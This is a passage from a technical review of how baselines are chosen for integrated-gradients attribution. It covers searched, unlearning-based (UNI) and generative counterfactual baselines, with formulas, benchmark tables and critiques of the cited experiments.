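*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGMA, which lowers the model's confidence by trial and error. Each step begins with a pattern Δ that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel at random. SIGMA measures the confidence after adding a small multiple of Δ to the image and after subtracting it, then moves the image in the direction that gave the lower confidence. The move is larger when the two confidences differ more. The search ends when the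 confidence drops below 1%.

The attributions come from ordinary gradients. If $x_k$ is the image after k steps and $g_k$ the gradient of the confidence there, SIGMA computes

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k\, \frac{f_c(x_{k-1}) - f_c(x_k)}{\sum_j g_{k,j}} .$$

The fraction scales each gradient map so that its pixels add up to the fall in confidence at that step. Steps on the flat part of the path therefore contribute little. In one photograph of a ladybird, gradients from the steep part identified the pixels that restore the confidence far better than gradients from the flat part did.

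This scaling guarantees completeness, but unlike IG, SIGMA does not account for how far each pixel moved. The division can also make the scores unstable when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. Suppose the confidence falls by 0.1 and two pixels have gradients of 4 and −3. Their scores are 0.4 and −0.3. If the gradients were 3 and −4 instead, the scores would be −0.3 and 0.4, so both scores change sign although neither gradient does. Averaging over several runs may hide such jumps without making the signs meaningful.

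Henry and colleagues averaged seven runs per image. The table compares the results with those of IG from a black baseline, on 1,000 images from each data set. The softmax information curve (SIC) measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers as the highest-scoring pixels reappear. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies in a region marked by experts.

| Data and network | Measure | IG | SIGMA |
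|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SIC | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | SIC | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | SIC | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | SIC | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | SIC | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | Pointing game | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Baggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | SIC | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Baggage X-rays, InceptionV3 | Pointing game | 0.23 | 0.58 |

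SIGMA had a small lead on most of the SIC tests. The differences were much larger in the pointing game, but went in opposite directions for lung nodules and for knives in suitcases. One possible reason is that IG with a black baseline favours bright pixels, which helps it find nodules because they are bright spots on a dark background, but doesn't help it find knives.

The images at the end of SIGMA's path support the adversarial-example objection. Henry and colleagues describe them as "recognisable to humans" despite their near-zero confidence. Seven runs from one goldfish photograph ended with the network predicting a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead, but the images were not near those classes in a map of the network's internal features. Adding such images to the baggage classifier's training data made it more resistant to noise and to another attack. This is a good reason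 to use them for training, but it doesn't make them suitable baselines, because they still contain the original object.

Henry and colleagues also report the standard error of each pixel's score across runs, which shows how much the random choices affect the map. It can't detect a fault common to all the runs. If the goldfish stays visible in every run, the standard error may be small even though the baseline doesn't represent the goldfish's absence.

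### Whether these baselines avoid outside assumptions

Supporters of searched baselines reply that fixed ones have worse biases. Choi and colleagues argue that a baseline found by optimising against the model adds no assumptions about colour or texture beyond those already in the model. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) makes the related point that adversarial examples are clearly defined once the model is given, so nobody has to decide what an empty image looks like. Sarpong and Commey list adversarial baselines as a recognised option for users who want the output at the baseline to be meaningful in itself.

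Wang and colleagues make a strong case that the baseline's colour affects IG's attributions. They show a picture of a black dog and a white dog, which the network labels "Labrador retriever". Which dog IG rated as more important depended on whether the baseline was black or white. BIG rated the black dog as more important, and a further experiment in which they altered the picture supported this.

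The search may still add assumptions. The linear example gave different shares when the distance limit applied to each feature separately, and nothing in the model determines which limit is right. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ still creates a blind spot in IG, which now covers the pixels that the search left unchanged instead of those of a particular colour. The baseline is clearly defined as the closest adversarial example, but nobody can compute that exactly for a large network. The baseline that users get depends on the attack, its step size and its starting point.

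A minimum-confidence baseline is a natural choice for finding which small changes to an input would overturn a prediction. To explain which visible features support the prediction, the search must also distinguish an image with no elephant from one that still shows an elephant the model fails to recognise. Confidence in the elephant class can be low for both, so other methods constrain the model's whole output or require the baseline to be a realistic image.

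## Searching for a baseline by unlearning the input

Lowering the confidence in one class doesn't specify how far it should fall or which other classes should gain. Choi and colleagues use a second model to determine both in their method UNI (short for "unlearning-based neural interpretations"), which they presented in a talk at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They copy the network, change the copy's weights so that it partly unlearns the image, and record the copy's output for that image. The baseline is a nearby image for which the original network's output matches the recorded output as closely as the search can manage.

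Machine unlearning is normally used to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) mentions two uses, protecting copyrighted material and honouring a person's "right to be forgotten". The most reliable way is to train a new model without those examples, but this often takes too much computation. Approximate methods change the existing weights instead. Those with guarantees usually estimate what the retrained weights would have been, then add noise to hide the remaining error. Gradient ascent is a cruder method. It reverses ordinary training by moving the weights along the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's error, so the model gets worse on the chosen example.

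### The algorithm

Let F(z; θ) be the list of class probabilities that a network with weights θ gives to an image z. UNI starts with a single step of gradient ascent. If g is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss on the image x and its label y, the copy's weights are

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

Dividing by the gradient's length means that the weights always move a distance η, whether the network was sure of the label or not.

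Next comes a search for a change δ to the image that makes the original network's output match the copy's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch:

$$\mathcal{C}(\delta) = \sum_k F_k(x;\hat\theta)\,\ln\frac{F_k(x;\hat\theta)}{F_k(x+\delta;\theta)}.$$

It is zero if all the class probabilities agree. Each round of the search moves δ a short way against the gradient of this mismatch and then rescales it to length ε:

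$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \mu\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{C}(\delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}.$$

After T rounds, the baseline is x′ = x + δ. The method then runs ordinary IG from x′ to x in B steps with the original weights, since the altered copy only supplies the target for the search.

The default settings are η = 1, T = 10, ε = 0.25, μ = 0.1 and B = 15. One explanation therefore takes about 26 gradients: one for the weights, ten for the search and 15 for IG. That is few for a searched baseline and comparable to the number needed to run IG from a black image.

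The rescaling in UNI always places the baseline exactly ε from the input, whereas the projection in the usual search for low confidence pulls the image back only if it has gone too far. The rescaling rules out the useless baseline that equals the input, but it also prevents the search from returning a closer image that would match better.

A distance of 0.25 is very small for a photograph. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the search spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 colour image, each number moves by about 0.0006, or a sixth of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the search concentrates the change in 100 numbers, each moves by about six levels.

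### What the ascent step does to the target

With two classes and a linear model, UNI can give the same baseline as a plain search for low confidence. For example, the logit $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ is 2 at the input (1, 1), which gives a confidence of 0.88. The ascent step lowers both coefficients and the constant by $1/\sqrt{3}$ each, or about 0.58, so the copy's logit for this input is 0.27 and its confidence is 0.57.

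The search now looks for a point where the original model also has a confidence of 0.57. The gradient of the mismatch is a multiple of (3, 4), so if δ starts at zero, it moves directly against the coefficients. Rescaling gives a baseline of (0.85, 0.80), where the confidence is 0.68. This is the lowest confidence within 0.25 of the input, so the search cannot reach its target. The two features get 36% and 64% of the total, as in the linear case of the previous section. Unlearning affected the result here only by setting the direction of the search, and minimising the confidence would have given the same direction.

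The two searches can differ when there are more than two classes, because the copy's output also specifies how to divide the lost probability among the other classes. The effect is easiest to see if only the last layer's weights change. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the ascent step lowers the logit of the explained class in proportion to $1 - p_c$ and raises every other logit in proportion to its probability $p_k$. Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "elephant", 0.2 for "rhinoceros" and 0.1 for "hippopotamus". If the step lowers the elephant logit by 1.5, it raises the other two by 1 and 0.5. The copy's probabilities are then 0.18, 0.63 and 0.19.

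So the copy gives the highest probability to the class that was in second place, rather than becoming undecided, and the search then looks for an image that the original network would classify as a rhinoceros. If the search does this by adding rhinoceros-like patterns, the baseline is confounded in the same way as the flatworm baseline with grid lines. In a real network the earlier layers also change, so the probabilities won't follow this rule exactly, but nothing in the ascent step favours an output that means "no object".

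### Matching the whole output

A weaker condition would require the baseline to match only the copy's confidence in the explained class. Choi and colleagues defend their stricter condition with their toy model of three bell-shaped (Gaussian) components. They fitted the model to the points (1, 1), (2, 5) and (4, 3), then made it unlearn (2, 5).

As a simplified example, suppose the components peak at 1, 2 and 4, with heights of 1, 5 and 3, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The input is 2. If unlearning lowers the middle component's height to 2, the copy's total output at the input is 2.14. The original model has the same total output at four input values.

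| Position | First component | Middle component | Last component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: the copy at 2 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.14 |
| 1.15 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 2.14 |
| 2.67 | 0.00 | 2.05 | 0.09 | 2.14 |
| 3.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| 4.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

At 3.58 and 4.41, nearly all of the output comes from the last component, which has little to do with the input. A limit on distance excludes both points. At 1.15, the middle component has shrunk, but the first has grown and makes up almost half the total. The only point where the middle component has shrunk without another replacing it is 2.67, and comparing the components one by one identifies this point.

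For a classifier, the class probabilities correspond to the components. Matching all of them should prevent the search from lowering "elephant" by raising an arbitrary class to which the copy doesn't give a high probability. But the analogy is loose, because the toy model has only one input and three outputs, so matching the outputs almost determines the baseline. An ImageNet classifier has far more inputs than outputs, so a huge number of images could still match, as with neutral baselines. The image the search finds depends on the starting value of δ, which the published algorithm doesn't specify.

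### Proximity, low curvature and rising confidence

Choi and colleagues set three conditions for the path from the baseline to the image. The first is proximity, which they consider necessary for a smooth change along the path. They support this with a result by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret about piecewise-linear networks, which divide the input space into regions and are linear within each one. The result concerns attributions that depend only on the linear piece containing the input. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, these attributions can satisfy completeness only if the baseline and the input lie in the same connected region.

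*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) provides some evidence for the worry about long paths. It measured where several methods accumulate their attributions. IG, Guided IG (which moves pixels with small gradients first) and Blur-IG (whose path consists of increasingly blurred images) accumulated most of them early in the path, far from the image. Structure near a distant baseline can therefore dominate the explanation.

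If the path is so short that the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region, the gradient of a logit is constant along it, and IG reduces to that gradient multiplied by x − x′. UNI can therefore escape saturation only if the output changes a lot within a distance of 0.25. It did on the networks tested, but keeping the baseline close to the input doesn't ensure this.

The second condition, low curvature, reduces the error that comes from using a limited number of steps. The bound on this error also grows with the square of the distance between the input and the baseline, and distance probably matters more here. A uniform mid-grey image is about 194 from a black image on the scale used above, almost 800 times as far as UNI's baseline is from its input. If the curvature were the same, the bound would be about 600,000 times smaller for UNI, regardless of which image the search had found.

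Choi and colleagues show heatmaps made with 1, 15 and 30 steps and note that UNI's attributions are consistent, while IG's change. With one step, the sum uses only the gradient at the input. If that single gradient gives nearly the same map as 30 gradients, the path adds little information beyond the local gradient.

They also claim that unlearning smooths the model around the image. Even if so, IG runs on the original weights, so smoothing a copy of the model doesn't make the path smoother. Their evidence for low curvature is plots of confidence along the path and a score for how steadily confidence rises. Neither measures curvature, since a steep S-shaped curve rises all the way and still bends sharply.

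That score belongs to the third condition, which is that confidence should rise steadily from the baseline to the input. The reason given for this condition is partly mistaken, because completeness holds even if confidence falls somewhere along the path. Its proof only adds up changes in output, and some of those changes can be negative. Choi and colleagues wrote in an earlier version that completeness fails in that case, and the published version still says that a rising path preserves it. The more modest benefit of rising confidence is that contributions from different parts of the path are less likely to cancel, so less information about them is lost in the final scores.

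The scores are rank correlations between position on the path and confidence. UNI's average scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across six networks, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for IG from a black image, 0.27 to 0.88 for Blur-IG and 0.38 to 0.46 for Guided IG. UNI meets its own condition, but a short path from a low-confidence point will usually meet it too. In the linear example, confidence rises at every step for any baseline that the search reaches by moving against the coefficients.

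### Results on six image networks

All six networks were trained on ImageNet. Four are convolutional (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-v2-small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and VGG-16) and two are transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny). Besides the methods already mentioned, Choi and colleagues compared UNI with AGI, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, a version of the plain gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

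The insertion and deletion tests used 10,000 images and inserted or deleted 10% of the pixels at each step. The scores are areas under the confidence curve, so higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion. In the table, "best other" is the best result from a method other than UNI and IG.

| Network | Insertion: UNI | IG | Best other | Deletion: UNI | IG | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
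| ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.56 (AGI) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 (guided backpropagation) |
| EfficientNet-v2-small | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.51 (Blur-IG) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 (AGI) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.56 (Guided IG) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 (guided backpropagation) |
| VGG-16 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.47 (AGI) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 (Guided IG) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.59 (Blur-IG) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.13 (AGI) |
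| Swin-Tiny | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.63 (Blur-IG) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 (AGI and guided backpropagation) |

UNI did best on insertion for every network, often by a wide margin. On deletion, it did best for four networks and was slightly behind AGI for the other two. The scores vary a lot between images. For example, UNI's insertion score for VGG-16 averages 0.56, with a spread of 0.335. If the spread is a standard deviation, an average over 10,000 images is accurate to about 0.003, so the large leads on insertion are not due to chance.

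The image that insertion starts from is a bigger concern. Choi and colleagues describe it only as "a featureless baseline", and they also call UNI's own baselines featureless. A black, blurred or unlearned starting image could give quite different curves, and starting from UNI's baseline would probably favour UNI.

Another comparison ranked the methods very differently on the same kind of network. In the UNI experiments, Blur-IG came last on deletion for all six networks, scoring 0.27 on ResNet-18 against 0.10 for IG. When Martino and Tschiatschek tested ResNet-18, Blur-IG did much better than IG, scoring 0.096 against 0.178, though the blurring in their test may have helped it. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* likewise found Blur-IG strongest on insertion and deletion when it ranked pixels by the size of their scores. If a method can go from last place to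 first when the test changes, UNI's lead may also depend on the test.

The third measure, MuFidelity, replaces a random 25% of the pixels rather than choosing them by rank. It repeats this many times, and the score is the correlation between the fall in confidence and the sum of the replaced pixels' attributions.

| Network | UNI | IG | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 (AGI) |
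| EfficientNet-v2-small | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 (AGI) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 (Guided IG) |
| VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.14 (AGI) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 (AGI) |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.13 (AGI) |

Choi and colleagues report that UNI was best in all cases but one, ConvNeXt-Tiny, where AGI (0.17) also beat it. On two more networks, UNI and AGI tied to two decimal places. All the correlations are weak, since even a correlation of 0.18 means the attributions account for only about 3% of the variation in confidence. UNI's spreads, from 0.046 to 0.141, are nearly as large as its averages.

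The scores are also absolute values, so a method with all its signs reversed would score as well as a correct one. Taking absolute values also inflates low scores. With 100 random draws per image, meaningless attributions would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.08. The comparison includes no random control, so it is hard to tell how much of a score like 0.12 is due to chance.

### Attacks on the attributions

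For the robustness test, Choi and colleagues attacked each image with the fast gradient sign method, a simple method that changes every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack is meant to change the attributions without changing the predicted label. They compared the attributions before and after the attack, using two of the measures described earlier, Spearman's rank correlation and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

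| Network | Correlation: UNI | IG | Best other | Overlap: UNI | IG | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.271 | 0.088 | 0.139 (DeepLIFT) | 37.3% | 20.0% | 25.3% (Blur-IG) |
| EfficientNet-v2-small | 0.302 | 0.009 | 0.076 (Blur-IG) | 39.4% | 17.4% | 23.3% (Blur-IG) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.292 | 0.010 | 0.127 (Blur-IG) | 34.8% | 15.0% | 26.2% (Blur-IG) |
| VGG-16 | 0.290 | 0.143 | 0.108 (DeepLIFT) | 35.7% | 25.5% | 25.3% (Blur-IG) |
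| ViT-B/16 | 0.319 | 0.018 | 0.066 (Blur-IG) | 40.7% | 17.1% | 21.7% (Blur-IG) |

The table omits Swin-Tiny because its published results are identical to ResNet-18's for every method on both measures, which is almost certainly a copying error.

UNI's attributions changed much less under the attack than the other methods' did on every network. They still changed a great deal, since a correlation of 0.3 means that most of the original order is gone. The test left out AGI and Guided IG, which came closest to UNI in several of the earlier tests, so the results don't show whether robustness is specific to unlearning or common to methods that search near the image.

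Part of UNI's advantage could come from the signs of the scores. UNI's baseline, like others found by a short move against the gradient, should give almost no negative scores. IG from a black image gives both positive and negative scores, and an attack that flips a sign moves a pixel from one end of the ranking to the other. If the test ranked signed scores, it penalised IG for sign changes that can rarely occur in UNI's scores. Ranking all the methods by absolute value would settle this.

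### The language-model test

Choi and colleagues also tried UNI on three small language models. Here they scored the models' internal activations instead of the input features. The standard for comparison was activation patching, which swaps one activation between the baseline and the original text, reruns the model and records the change in output. That requires a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from a gradient,

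$$A_e(x) = \big(e(x) - e(x')\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_e F(x'),$$

where e is an activation and F is the logit of the model's most likely next token. The estimate is poor where the output doesn't change linearly with the activation.

On 100 prompts, the researchers computed the distance between the estimated effects and those from activation patching (smaller is better), once with UNI's baseline and once with a random one.

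| Model | UNI baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3.12 | 6.64 |
| GPT-2 medium | 15.26 | 35.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.25 | 10.17 |

UNI's baseline roughly halves the distance, and the researchers had not tuned any settings for language. But the distance also depends on the size of the effects. A baseline close to the input changes every activation less, so the true and estimated effects both shrink, along with the distance between them. A baseline equal to the input would make all the effects zero and get a perfect score. To show that UNI's estimates are more accurate, the researchers would have to divide the distance by the size of the true effects, or use a random baseline as close to the input as UNI's.

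### Whether the baseline is featureless

According to its abstract, UNI "succeeds in erasing salient features". The 70% to 95% fall in confidence fits that claim, but the tiny perceptual distance from the original image doesn't. Choi and colleagues measured that distance with LPIPS, which compares the internal features a trained network computes for two images. The distance averaged 0.014 to 0.025 when that network was VGG and 0.001 to 0.004 when it was AlexNet.

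LPIPS compares the features that VGG and AlexNet compute, not raw pixels, so its low values can't be dismissed as a failure to detect a meaningful change. They show that the baseline keeps almost all of the photograph's features. For example, the baselines for VGG-16 cut that network's confidence by 72%, but their LPIPS distance from the photographs, measured with a closely related VGG network, was only 0.017. If the search had erased the elephant from a photograph, the features in other networks should have changed noticeably.

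The result for text is even clearer. When the researchers converted each embedding in a text baseline to the nearest real token, they got the original text back, so a human reader would see no word missing. The perturbation alone didn't decode to anything interesting either.

Choi and colleagues would expect this, and they call the text result unsurprising. Under their proximity condition, a baseline that looked like a blank image would be too far from the input for a meaningful path. They also use "featureless" relative to a particular task, model and image. A baseline is featureless if it lacks whatever this network relied on, even if a person or another network could still recognize an elephant in it. They support this by showing that UNI gives different maps for different networks, with grid-like patterns for ViT-B/16, which divides images into square patches, and smoother ones for convolutional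 networks.

The reply makes the claim consistent, but it doesn't distinguish an unlearned baseline from an adversarial example. UNI also lacks a smoothness penalty like Martino and Tschiatschek's, which would at least make it harder for the search to rely on faint speckles.

The altered copy may not have lost the features either. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) tested unlearning methods by looking at a network's internal representations as well as its outputs. After gradient ascent, a network could give the wrong labels while still encoding most of what it was meant to forget. This happened with ResNet-50 and also with ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, two of the networks in the UNI experiments. The 2025 tests made networks forget 100 whole classes, while UNI takes a single step on one image, so there is little reason to expect UNI to change the representations more deeply.

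### Unlearning an image the network never learned

Machine unlearning ideally produces the model that training without the example would have produced. The heatmaps in the UNI paper explain images from ImageNet's test set, which the networks had not trained on. Leaving such an image out of training changes nothing, so the ideal unlearned model is the original one. The image already produces that model's output exactly, so it could serve as its own baseline, and IG from that baseline gives every pixel a score of zero.

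UNI produces useful attributions only because gradient ascent makes the network worse on the given image, whether or not the network ever learned from it. That may still be a reasonable way to define absence, but the rationale for machine unlearning doesn't carry over to it. A copy of the network that had never seen elephants would match the idea of an absent feature more closely than a copy that does badly on one image of an elephant. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could unlearn a group of images that share a concept.

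*GUDA* (2026) shows how researchers could check such a copy. It traces an image generator's output back to groups of training images, using unlearned models as substitutes for models trained without each group. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also trained ten models from scratch, each without a different one of the ten classes, so they had examples of what the unlearned models were supposed to imitate. The UNI experiments include no retrained models. The paper also doesn't report how well the altered copies classify other images, so a copy may have lost much more than the features of the unlearned image.

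Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, guard against that kind of damage. They explain a prediction by scoring the training examples instead of the input features, and they too get their baseline by unlearning. They change the weights to

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta\; -L^{\text{test}}(\hat z;\theta) + \lambda\, L^{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

which raises the loss on the test example $\hat z$ while the second term keeps the model accurate on its training data. The altered model's predictions then replace the training labels, and the method adds up each example's influence as the labels change back to the real ones. Yang and colleagues considered giving every example the same label or shuffling the labels, but decided that this would change the model too much and make the path too long. This is the same argument from proximity as in UNI.

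Yang and colleagues tested the method by predicting how the loss would change if the model were trained on only some of the examples. On handwritten digits, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the true losses, compared with 0.14 for the best of three other methods. They also used the method to explain a prediction for an image of a 4 that looked like a 9. Unlearning the label "4" identified similar 4s as examples that supported the prediction. Strengthening the label instead identified 9s that looked like the image as examples that counted against it. These results suggest that a baseline found by unlearning can be informative, but they don't show how much the baseline contributed, because the experiments compared whole methods.

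### The missing comparison

The UNI experiments have the same gap. UNI combines a very short distance, a gradient search near the image and a target from an altered copy of the network. The main methods it is tested against differ from it in several ways at once. IG from a black image has a distant baseline and no search, while AGI searches towards other classes and follows a curved path. The paper doesn't compare UNI with the obvious alternative of minimising the confidence directly, using the same distance, number of rounds and number of IG steps.

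Without that comparison, nobody can say whether unlearning improves the attributions. In the linear example with two classes it made no difference, and over a distance of 0.25 a deep network may be close to linear. The target could matter more with 1,000 classes, because it determines which of them should gain probability. A second control would be a step of the same length in a random direction, which would show how much of the stability comes from the distance alone. The first comparison only requires replacing the KL divergence with the confidence in the explained class.

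No one appears to have independently replicated UNI's results, and two later comparisons of attribution methods omit it. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) compares its own method with IG, AGI, DeepLIFT and two others on 1,000 ImageNet images, and Martino and Tschiatschek compare theirs with ten methods on six networks.

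## Realistic counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline is a realistic version of the same input without the thing being explained, such as a scan of the same patient in the same position but with no tumour. If nothing else differs, the change in the model's output must come from the tumour. The removal is visible, whereas a person looking at UNI's baseline for an image of an elephant would still see the elephant.

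*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* calls this semantic missingness and sets three conditions. The model's score for the explained class must be near neutral, the baseline must be an image that could really occur, and it must be close to the input. A healthy scan from another patient fails the last condition because the two heads differ in size, shape and position. An adversarial version of the patient's own scan is close to the input and gets a low score, but it still contains the tumour. Its score is low because of a faint added pattern that no scanner would produce.

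### How a generative model makes one

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, combined the three conditions into one objective. They wanted to explain why a classifier chose one class and not a particular other class c, so their baseline is

$$x' = \arg\min_z\ \|x - z\| - \ln R(z) - \ln S_c(z).$$

R(z) is the probability that z is a realistic image, and $S_c(z)$ is the probability that the classifier being explained assigns to class c. Without the middle term, this would be an ordinary adversarial attack.

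R has no known formula, so a generative adversarial network (GAN) was trained instead. The generator produces images, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism. The classifier being explained, with its weights fixed, is used to check whether each image belongs to class c. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the resulting baseline keeps the C-shaped stroke on the left, erases the top right and closes the lower loop.

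Shih and colleagues tested the baselines on photographs of objects pasted onto scenes, treating each pair of object and scene as a class. When two classes are compared, the attribution should fall on whichever part differs between them. They scored each baseline by dividing the average attribution per pixel in the shared area by that in the differing area, so lower is better. GANMEX scored 0.75, expected gradients and the nearest training image of the other class both scored 0.85, and a black baseline scored 1.59. But when only the scene differed, GANMEX scored 1.03, so the shared object still got about as much attribution per pixel as the scene.

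Other methods search a generator's latent space, the short lists of numbers from which it builds images. Changing these numbers tends to change whole features, such as a moustache, rather than scattered pixels. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) trained a small network to predict how such changes affect the classifier's score and the image's similarity to the original, then followed that network's gradient. Their search needs only the classifier's outputs, and a direction found on one image could change the classifier's decision across a whole data set.

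### MedXGAN and the latent path

Even with a perfect counterfactual, the straight path contains images in which the tumour is half faded. Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022), in *medXGAN*, therefore moved through the latent space. Their generator G takes two lists of numbers, $z_1$ for the patient's anatomy and $z_2$ for signs of disease. During training, $z_2$ is zero for healthy images and random for diseased ones, and the loss penalises the generator when the classifier being explained disagrees with the intended label.

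To explain a real scan, they search for the $z_1$ and $z_2$ that best reproduce its pixels and the classifier's output. Setting $z_2$ to zero then gives the baseline, a healthy version of the same anatomy. Latent integrated gradients is

$$\mathrm{LIG} = \big[G(z_1, z_2) - G(z_1, 0)\big] \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)\, d\alpha ,$$

where the disease gradually appears as α rises.

This formula can break completeness because it multiplies each pixel's total change by its average gradient, which is correct only if the pixel changes at a constant speed. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ and the path is (α, α²) with α going from 0 to 1, the average gradients are 1/3 and 1/2. Both features change by 1, so the scores add up to 5/6, although the output rises by 1. Multiplying the gradient by the actual change at each step and summing would give 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 1.

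The method also explains the reconstruction rather than the real scan. Dravid and colleagues show examples of heavily zoomed-in images whose reconstructions lose many details. On ordinary images the search was stable, with runs from different random starts giving latent codes with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for brain scans and 0.99 for chest X-rays, where 1 means the same direction. Dravid and colleagues did not measure how much the attributions varied between runs.

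On brain scans, latent IG gave nonzero scores to about a fifth as many pixels as IG with a black-image baseline. The resulting map is cleaner, but it can still highlight the wrong area.

### IG2 and its counterfactual search

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, do without a generator. They pick a reference image $x^r$ from another class and change the input until the network represents the two similarly:

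$$\min_\delta\ \big\|\tilde f(x + \delta) - \tilde f(x^r)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the list of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The search uses gradient descent with fixed-size steps. Its final image is the baseline, and the images along the way form the path. For each pixel, every step multiplies the gradient of the explained output by the gradient of the distance to the reference and adds the product to the pixel's score.

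The reference does not have to be aligned with the input, because it is not itself the baseline. Zhuo and Ge explained why a digit was classified as a 1 and not a 7. When they shifted the 1 around the frame, the highlighted area moved with it. Expected gradients compared the 1 directly with 7s, and the area it highlighted did not follow the digit.

Nothing in Zhuo and Ge's objective keeps the baseline close to real data, although they say it stays close. They describe the search as working like an adversarial attack without the limit on distance from the input. Matching a whole layer is stricter than lowering a single confidence score, but many unrealistic images could still match, as with neutral and unlearned baselines.

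IG2 still performed well on ImageNet, scoring 0.81 for agreement with known regions, compared with 0.75 for KernelSHAP, 0.67 for expected gradients and 0.54 for IG from a black image. On maps of defects in silicon wafers it scored 0.85, about level with expected gradients and slightly below DeepSHAP. These scores measure the combined effect of the baseline and the path.

### What "missing" means in medicine

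A black or empty image is an especially poor baseline when the disease shows up as something missing. In oesophageal manometry, which records pressure as a patient swallows, several disorders appear as weak or absent pressure, so the diseased areas have low values. A black baseline also has low values there, so IG gives those areas little or no attribution. The same problem can arise in a chest X-ray, where a collapsed lung can appear as a dark region.

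*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, supports counterfactual baselines with a bound. Let $x^*$ be a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels. IG from $x^*$ gives every other pixel zero. For any other baseline b,

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x, b) - \mathrm{IG}(x, x^*)\| \le \left(G + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x - x^*\|\right)\|b - x^*\| ,$$

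with G and λ as in the earlier bound for a small change to the input.

The bound guarantees a small error for a baseline near the perfect one, $x^*$, but it doesn't rank baselines reliably. If the tumour is small, the scan itself is closer to $x^*$ than a black image is, yet using the scan as its own baseline makes every attribution zero.

The researchers tested the idea in a setting where $x^*$ is known. They added artificial tumours to half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. The original scans were the perfect counterfactuals. The attributions gradually got worse as the researchers moved the baseline from the original scan, through their generated versions, to a black image.

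### The medical experiments

The main comparison used classifiers trained on 3,805 manometry recordings, 10,675 chest X-rays and 3,126 brain scans. Attributions were computed for 80, 263 and 277 diseased images, respectively, for which outlines of the diseased area were available.

They generated the healthy versions in two ways:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a latent code and can decode it again. Gradient descent changes the code until the classifier is 99% confident that the decoded image is healthy, or for at most 50 steps. No term keeps the image close to the original, so closeness depends on starting from the patient's own code.
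- A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, receives the scan with noise added and cleans it up while aiming for the label "healthy". The added noise blurs out the disease but leaves the coarse anatomy. This method never consults the classifier.

The table shows the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outlined area. Lower is better.

| Baseline or method | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
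|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Expected gradients, all training data | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Expected gradients, 50 healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Latent IG, adapted to the VAE | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
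| Earlier counterfactual method for tabular records | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Guided IG | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
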